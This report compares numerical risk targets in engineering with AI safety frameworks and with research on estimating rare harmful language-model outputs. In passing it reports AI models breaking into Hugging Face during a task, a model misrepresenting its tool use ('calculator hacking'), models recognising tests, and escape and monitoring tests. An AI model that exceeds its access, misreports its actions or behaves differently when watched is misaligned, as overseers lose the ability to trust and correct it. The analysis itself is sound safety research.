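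An engineer can check whether somebody applied a safety factor of 1.5. OpenAI's main example of a margin is instead a rule for uncertain cases, under which it treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. In August 2026 OpenAI applied this rule to a model called Astra. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company found that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and many training and testing jobs stayed paused until they met that standard. The threshold had these effects although OpenAI had not calculated a probability that Astra would cause a disaster.

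### Deaths and dollars in American state laws

American state laws set numerical thresholds for the severity of harm. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) concerns models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as an attack with a chemical weapon that the model gave expert help with, or the model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's framework uses the same figures for California and the EU, but counts only deaths.

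The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Neither state sets a maximum probability. The words "foreseeable" and "material" exclude remote risks. A lawyer would probably call a 1 in 100 chance of a model killing 51 people in a year material, and a 1 in 10 million chance not material, but the definition gives no number for where between them a risk stops being material. In the terms of EN 1990, the states have defined a consequence class without assigning it a β. California's largest developers must instead publish a framework that includes thresholds of their own choosing, and then follow it.

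A numerical limit also depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves California's definition to separate compliance documents. Its threshold for new biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A probability that might be tolerable for an accident with 51 victims would be far too high for a pandemic, so the same limit could not be used for both definitions.

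### "Strong arguments" in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, pairs capability thresholds with recommended safeguards. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This limits the increase in probability without giving a number, so a developer could read "significantly" as a 10% increase in the risk or a tenfold one.

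The most precise number in the policy concerns the pace of research. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In its example, normal progress makes training nine times more effective in a year, through three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, and

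9 × 9 = 81

so training would become about 81 times more effective, rather than 18 times. An outsider with the company's data could in principle check this threshold. Once a model crosses it, however, the developer again has to make a strong argument that the model is safe.

Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because safety also depends on what other developers do. It says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards will be enough, and admits that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Structural engineers had a similar problem with probability distributions, and the JCSS dealt with it by standardising them.

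Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses likelihoods in words. One of its claims is that severe misalignment (the model having harmful goals) that is present across many situations and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. To combine the two claims, a reader has to supply numbers. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 70%. The chance that the problem exists and the safeguards would not contain it is then

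0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003

or 1 in 330. With 5% and 60%, which are also fair readings, it is 1 in 50. Anthropic may have neither in mind, and a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic. The words are still too loose for anybody to test them against a limit.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds more generally that safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. One of the open problems it lists is how to decide what risk is acceptable.

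### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper followed a July attack in which OpenAI's own models, while trying to complete a task, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

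Ideally the documentation would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the approach to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

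The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures in OpenAI's guidelines. Developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating, contain the model in a sealed computing environment that they repeatedly test by trying to break out of it themselves, monitor what the model does, and store records of its activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

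*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure for approving a training run. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If an urgent alert during training goes unanswered past its deadline, the run pauses automatically.

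The dissenting report has much the same purpose as Denmark's third-party check of structures whose failure would be most serious, except that the reviewer works for the company being reviewed.

The proposal's limits are "blocking thresholds" linked to how far a model recognises that it is being tested, and deadlines for answering alerts. Either could halt a training run, but neither limits the probability of a disaster. Anthropic researchers who sketched safety cases in 2024 wrote that such a case should ideally conclude with "a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying the system.

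OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. It says these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

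### Proposals for new limits

Company leaders have also called for binding rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory, capability-based national regulation in the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation in November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that they include compulsory risk assessments before training, independent testing, and powers for regulators to block a model whose risks they consider unacceptable. To use that power, a regulator would need some idea of what is unacceptable, but the summary includes no figure.

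On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported an OpenAI proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows. OpenAI would base them on a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text, called perplexity, and on other tests. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor the model.

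Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If it gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides its text. If a model gives a whole sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is √10,000 = 100 when it reads the sentence as two pieces, but the fourth root of 10,000, or 10, when it reads it as four. Companies divide text differently, so their figures aren't comparable without a common convention, much as a β means little without its reference period. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that comparisons between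 laboratories are difficult and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but nobody outside the company can verify them.

An organisation would have to write a common convention. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for AI safety by early 2027.

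### Automated driving

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria that take into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. A note in the regulation gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

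A driverless taxi that operates 20 hours a day runs for 7,300 hours a year. At the suggested rate it would cause

7,300 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.00073

deaths a year, or about one in 1,400 years. A fleet of 10,000 such taxis would cause about seven deaths a year and still meet the criterion.

The regulation is binding, but a manufacturer can replace its figure with another measure or method if it shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The target indices in EN 1990 have a similar status. The figure applies to the automated driving system as a whole, so the manufacturer decides how much of the risk to allow for the neural network that recognises pedestrians and how much for the brakes or the sensors.

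### Aviation

Aviation has the strictest well-known figure. Koessler and colleagues quote 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The regulation itself requires such failures to be "extremely improbable", and the number comes from the guidance on how to comply.

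Regulators derived the number partly from past practice. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all the systems together. Regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic system failures, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

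A fleet that flies ten million hours a year would therefore suffer each of these failures about once a century. This failure rate was based on the risk the public had already accepted, as was the target reliability index of 3.0 that Ellingwood and his colleagues chose for American buildings.

The figure covers failures such as a broken pump or a short circuit. Engineers assign software an assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, rather than estimating the probability of a mistake in it. The most critical software needs the most rigorous development and testing. Aviation therefore handles design mistakes much as structural codes handle gross errors, through procedures outside the calculation.

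A learned component fits badly into this system because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and a reviewer cannot trace each part to a requirement. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency said it did not expect to accept learned components at the two most demanding assurance levels for the time being. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and recommends starting with lower-risk applications. Under either approach, a neural network could help a pilot spot a runway long before it could fly the aircraft without a backup.

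### Industrial safety functions

Factories and chemical plants use IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a circuit that stops a press when somebody reaches into it. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the limit on dangerous failures is 10⁻⁵ per hour at level 1 and 10⁻⁸ per hour at level 4. As in aviation, these limits cover random hardware faults, and the standard prescribes development methods to deal with software mistakes. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

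ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. It also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that is separated well enough from the safety function not to affect it. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements.

Separation lets a machine meet a numerical target even if nobody knows exactly how reliable its AI is. Suppose a learned controller moves a robot arm dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and a conventional sensor cuts the power on all but 1 in 10,000 of those occasions. The rate of dangerous movements that reach a person is at most

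0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

If the controller turns out to be ten times worse, the rate is 10⁻⁶. The calculation assumes that the two devices fail independently, so dust that blinds both the robot's camera and the sensor would make the true rate much higher.

The table compares the figures for these fields with the JCSS target for an ordinary office, which allows a failure probability of 0.000013 a year, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ an hour.

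| Field | Figure per hour | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems (US) | 10⁻⁹ | One type of catastrophic failure | Guidance on a binding rule |
| Fully automated vehicles (EU) | 10⁻⁷ | Deaths | Indicative note in a binding regulation |
| Industrial safety functions, level 4 | 10⁻⁸ | Dangerous failures of one function | Requirement of a technical standard |
| Office buildings (JCSS) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Failure of a structural member | Recommendation |

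The figures can't be used to rank the fields by safety, because a building is in use all year, an aircraft has many systems that can fail, and a dangerous failure in a factory may hurt nobody. Each field has a defined unit of exposure, such as an hour of flight or of driving. A general-purpose model has no obvious such unit, since one copy may answer a million harmless questions in the time another spends helping with a single attack.

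## Estimating an AI system's failure probability against a target

Suppose a regulator limited the probability that an AI service causes a serious failure in any one year. To check the service against that limit, an engineer would need the same four things as for a beam, each of which exists only in part for AI: a definition of failure, probability distributions for the inputs, a way to tell which inputs cause failure, and a unit of exposure.

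### Defining failure

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, write a limit state function for language models in the form that structural engineers use:

g = τ − r

where r measures how bad a response is and τ is the level that counts as a failure. The model fails when g is zero or less. They chose two failures that a computer can measure exactly: a response of at least 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and a response that consists almost entirely of repetition. Both waste computing power.

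Harm is harder to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Another AI model judged each response, scoring it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and responses that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

A judge's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 100,000 times, and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags about 101, 100 of them harmless, so the measured failure rate is about a hundred times too high. People can remove the false alarms by reading the 101 flagged responses, but they would have to read the rest to find the harmful responses that the judge missed.

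For agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, failures range from a badly formatted answer to a deleted database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use an AI judge to check whether an agent broke a rule, and give each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They then multiply the violation rate by the average severity. An agent that breaks minor rules in 4% of tasks gets the same result as one that breaks major rules in 1%:

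0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The weights determine whether those two agents count as equally safe, and there is no agreed basis for setting the weights. Rabanser and colleagues keep this result out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other measures would hide rare but severe failures.

### The distribution of inputs

Structural engineers have decades of snow records and floor-load surveys. The closest equivalent for AI is a record of what users type, which the developer normally keeps private.

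Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used such records at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysing about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To forecast how a new model would behave, they took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

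The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, which is close by structural standards. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, a factor of five changes β by only about 0.4. By comparison, the choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution changed the steel rod's failure probability by a factor of 180.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecasts do not cover business customers, conversations with attached files, or software that calls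 the model directly, because the data leave them out.

Outside researchers have to use public data. With WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Eshra and colleagues use an artificial distribution instead. They generate random 40-token strings with the help of a second language model, whose vocabulary determines which strings are likely. The distribution is explicit, so another tester could reproduce it, but the results depend heavily on the helper model. For one NVIDIA model, the probability of an overlong response was 0.545 with one helper and 0.0093 with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common scale for comparing models and warn against reading them as real-world failure rates. The JCSS standardised its distributions for a similar reason.

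An engineer also knows whether a building will be an office or a library, whereas a general-purpose model has no declared use, and its abilities depend on the tools and software that other companies connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### From input to failure

Engineers need a formula to predict whether a beam will break, and the formula adds its own error. An AI tester can avoid that error by running the system itself. However, the formula also shows how close a surviving beam came to failing, whereas a harmless response usually gives no sign of how close the model came to producing a harmful one.

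The same input can also produce different results on different attempts. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2s − 1)². An agent that always succeeds at 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest has a consistency of 1, while an agent that succeeds on 70% of its attempts at every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of only 0.16. A tester could avoid the tasks the first agent fails, but could not predict when the second would fail.

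Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months. They tested natural variation and faults such as a tool that stops responding, but not deliberate attacks.

### The unit of exposure

A yearly target for a service has to become a target for each query before anybody can test it. Suppose the service answers 1 billion queries a day, or 365 billion a year, and the regulator allows a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster each year. If the queries are independent, the yearly probability is almost exactly the number of queries times the failure probability per query, p, just as a building's fifty-year probability is about fifty times its annual one. The target for each query is therefore

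p = 0.00001 / 365,000,000,000 = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷

which is a β of 8.4. Even the brick wall with a β of 7.4, in the American calibration of 1980, had a higher failure probability.

Multiplying the failure probability per query by the number of queries approximates the chance of at least one failure only while the result is far below 1. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of a harmful response. This produces one harmful response a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, not 100%.

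The limit per query is much looser if the same target applies to each user instead of the whole service. Someone who sends 10 queries a day sends 3,650 a year, so a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 allows a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per query, which is 100 million times the limit for the whole service. Structural targets are more like the per-user target because they apply to each structure separately. Among a million offices that just met the JCSS target, about 13 would fail in an average year.

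A per-user target suits harm that affects only the user, such as injury from dangerous medical advice, but not harm from a response that helps somebody start a pandemic. The number of people a pandemic puts at risk doesn't depend on how many queries each of them sends.

Agents make it harder to choose the unit for a failure target. According to Williams and colleagues, one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each call has a 1 in a million chance of a serious failure, a task with 300 calls has a chance of about 3 in 10,000. If the limit is per hour, as in aviation, an agent that works twice as fast takes twice as many risky actions in an hour, so each action would have to be half as likely to fail.

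### What failure-free tests can prove

The simplest evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, this means n must be at least about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 in total.

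A system that only just meets the target will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 6 million.

For the service with 1 billion queries a day, demonstrating the yearly target would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ failure-free trials, or 300,000 years of its traffic. Demonstrating the per-user target would take 1.1 billion trials, about one day of traffic, though a judge would have to check every response. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%.

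Structural engineers do not test to these levels either. If a laboratory loads 100 rods to their working load and none breaks, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Engineers learn more by loading the rods until they break, because they can then calculate the average and coefficient of variation of the 100 measured strengths. If they assume a distribution, they can use those two numbers to estimate failure probabilities far below what the laboratory could observe directly. To do the same for AI, testers need a quantity that varies continuously and has the same distribution in testing and real use.

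### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried such a quantity. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in their experiments it outputs the token with the highest score. For a token that should never appear, they measure the gap between its score and the highest score, then fit a normal distribution to that gap over many inputs. If the token's score is on average 10 points too low, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then

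β = 10 / 2.5 = 4.0

and the token appears about 3 times in 100,000. The calculation is the same as for the roof beam, although Wu and Hilton used it only as a simple baseline and adjusted the formula to fit their data.

They compared it with more elaborate methods, including importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the change. If 20% of the altered inputs cause a failure, and each of those is 10,000 times rarer under the original distribution, the estimate is 0.2 / 10,000, or 1 in 50,000.

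The tests used three very small models, eight types of input, and tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton found these probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input, then gave each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolating from the scores, and both did better than ordinary random sampling.

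Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because none of the inputs it sampled produced them. Their method, which works on the model's internal values, was more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. An earlier method from Wu and Hilton could score better when underestimates were penalised much more, because it tended to overestimate. A regulator might prefer that method for a safety check, but the experiments used only models with one, two or four layers.

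In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that full-sized Claude models would give a harmful response to each query. This probability may be tiny but is rarely exactly zero. Their rule is that, for the worst queries, the logarithm of this probability shrinks in magnitude by a constant ratio each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

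For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a ratio of two-thirds. Applying the same ratio again gives:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Harm probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

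Jones and colleagues tested the rule on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted it to the ten worst queries out of 100 to 1,000 and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas forecasts from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the queries were too low 72% of the time. The choice of distribution therefore matters here, as it does for steel.

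Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same information in many other words. The forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while a year of traffic at 1 billion queries a day is more than 100 million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries.

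Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to a single query. They alter the model's internal values so that it gives harmful responses more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct the result by importance sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

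A query's harm probability is therefore the best current candidate for the role that strength plays in structural design, but it is far less stable. In one case, Angell and colleagues estimated a 1.3 in 10 million chance that a version of Meta's Llama model would respond harmfully when asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another AI model reword the request 25 times, without trying to trick Llama. The worst rewording had a 28% chance of a harmful response, about 2 million times higher. By comparison, the strength of a steel rod has a coefficient of variation of about 7%.

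### A method borrowed from structural engineering

Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001 in the journal *Probabilistic Engineering Mechanics*. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Eshra and colleagues started with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They generated new prompts by making small changes to those that had produced these long responses, keeping only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens. A tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the step raised the threshold to 8,118, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000. The estimate is

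0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, in which ordinary sampling would have found only about one failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens about 1 time in 76 under the same prompt distribution.

The method works because response length gives a continuous measure of progress towards failure. Progress towards, say, helping with a weapon is much harder to score. Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary sampling only where failures were common enough for both methods to find, so they make no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

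### Estimating the damage from misuse

A harmful response does damage only if somebody acts on it, so some researchers model the whole path from attacker to loss. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for cyberattacks. They apply the general method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model estimates

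yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

For instance, if 100 groups each made 10 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and a loss of $500,000 per success, they would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50%, the annual damage would be about $51 million.

Murray and colleagues first estimate the factors without AI, from past attacks and expert review. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two tests of hacking skill. Nine security experts answered for one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To extend the method to the other eight scenarios, the team used estimates from language models playing the part of experts.

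The results suggest that AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. They also disagreed more when the hacking tasks were harder. The language models' probabilities were similar to the experts', but the models often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, and their estimates were less uncertain.

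Multiplying the factors compounds the uncertainty. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be about nine times too high or too low. The true value behind an estimate of $10 million could then be anywhere from about $1 million to $90 million. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

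Ziosi and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) proposed systematic methods, adapted from nuclear power and aviation, for identifying and analysing AI risks.

### Users who search for failures

Some users of AI systems look for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, so the distribution of inputs depends on the system's weaknesses. The snow load on a roof, by contrast, doesn't depend on how strong the roof is. The JCSS leaves terrorism and war out of its robustness guidance, but a developer of a public AI service can't ignore attackers.

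An attacker can also repeat a request until it works. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt, an attacker who automates 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For the same reason, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000.

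Forecasts from ordinary traffic are therefore a poor guide to the failures a determined attacker could cause. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs that are very rare in training can become common when someone deliberately chooses them.

### Tests that a model can recognise

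Engineers correct for the speed of mill tests on steel by subtracting a known amount from the measured strength. A language model may also behave differently in a test than in use, but the size of the difference is unknown and could change with each version.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but also 5.4% of real conversations. The format often showed that a record came from a test, for example when a question looked like an exam question. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

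Recognising a test does not prove that the model behaves better in it. But if the model does behave better, 300,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound only on the failure rate in tests, not in real use. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem, and the rates of recognition in Williams and colleagues' simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Agents need a more elaborate simulation, because their actions change files and websites. For coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers used another model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it access to the original code and records of past tool calls. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one simulated record, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

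### New versions and shared flaws

An installed steel beam changes little in ten years, whereas the four releases that Williams and colleagues studied spanned only eight months. If each version counts as a new system, a tester has to repeat the 300,000 trials for each one.

Earlier versions of a model provide some evidence about a new one. For GPT-5.4, a forecast of no change from the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation, because many kinds of misbehaviour stayed about as common as before. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half. A tester could combine old and new evidence as the JCSS does when it gives its steel statistics the weight of 50 measurements. However, there is no established weight for evidence from an earlier AI model. New versions can also fail in new ways, as when calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1.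 Misbehaviour rates typically varied more during the life of one release than between neighbouring releases, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions along the way.

All copies of an AI model version share the same parameters, and so the same flaws. Suppose 100,000 buildings each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year. On average one fails, and the chance that more than five fail is about 1 in 1,700. Now suppose 100,000 copies of an AI model share a flaw that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being triggered in every copy at once. The average is still one failure a year, but almost every year has none, and in about 1 year in 100,000 all the copies fail. A target for average failure probability does not distinguish these two situations.

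More testing doesn't necessarily reveal a shared flaw. If there is a 1% chance that a model misbehaves in some circumstance that the tests leave out, a million more tests that also leave it out won't change that 1%. Structural engineers had the same problem with high-alumina cement.

Shared flaws also weaken backup systems. Suppose a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times, and a monitor misses 1 harmful response in 100. If the two fail independently, a harmful response gets through once in a million times. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model, and a fifth of the harmful responses are of a kind that neither copy recognises as harmful, the probability is

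0.0001 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.000021

or about 1 in 48,000, which is 21 times higher.

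## The case for and against numerical failure targets in AI rules

Nobody can yet estimate an AI system's failure probability as well as an engineer can estimate a beam's, so a legal limit on it would be based on rough estimates. Koessler and colleagues still favour limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, as long as the estimates inform decisions but don't determine them.

### Arguments for a limit

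A risk threshold applies to harm itself, whereas a capability threshold applies to abilities that tend to come before harm. A model that can help with a cyberattack may still do little damage if few attackers have access to it and their targets are well defended.

A common unit also lets a company compare dangers. Suppose the last $1 million it spends on preventing cyberattacks saves 0.01 lives a year on average, while another $1 million spent on preventing biological attacks would save 1. Moving the money to preventing biological attacks would save far more lives, but a company with a separate capability threshold for each danger might never make the comparison. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates would be enough to make it, even without a limit.

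A numerical limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse a high risk estimate. A company that has spent a billion dollars training a model and then finds a 3 in 10,000 chance of a disaster has a strong incentive to call that acceptable. If it had already set a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would have to add safeguards or openly break its own rule. A limit also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, so regulators don't have to write today's methods into law.

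Structural engineers set their first reliability targets after assessing existing buildings. In 1980 Ellingwood and his colleagues found that existing buildings had low β values under wind and earthquake loads, and they set lower targets for those loads. Their reasons were plausible, but an AI company could find equally plausible reasons to accept a high estimate of its system's failure probability. The 1980 targets constrained only later designs.

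### Arguments against a limit

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main objection. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, as the brick wall's β of 7.4 did in the 1980 study.

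Another common objection is that AI models, like electricity, have many uses that their suppliers can't foresee and shouldn't answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, much as courts don't hold people liable for every distant effect of their actions. A limit might count attacks that people carry out with a model's help, but not the effects of job losses.

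Choosing the limit also means deciding how much a human life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty, and people disagree about both. But companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

### Turning a limit into a simple check

Most industries that have risk thresholds use them directly. A company compares its own risk estimate with the limit and adds safeguards if the estimate is too high. Koessler and colleagues put more weight on indirect use, where the risk threshold helps set capability thresholds and the company checks its model against those. They mention one precedent, the American nuclear regulator, which uses its safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

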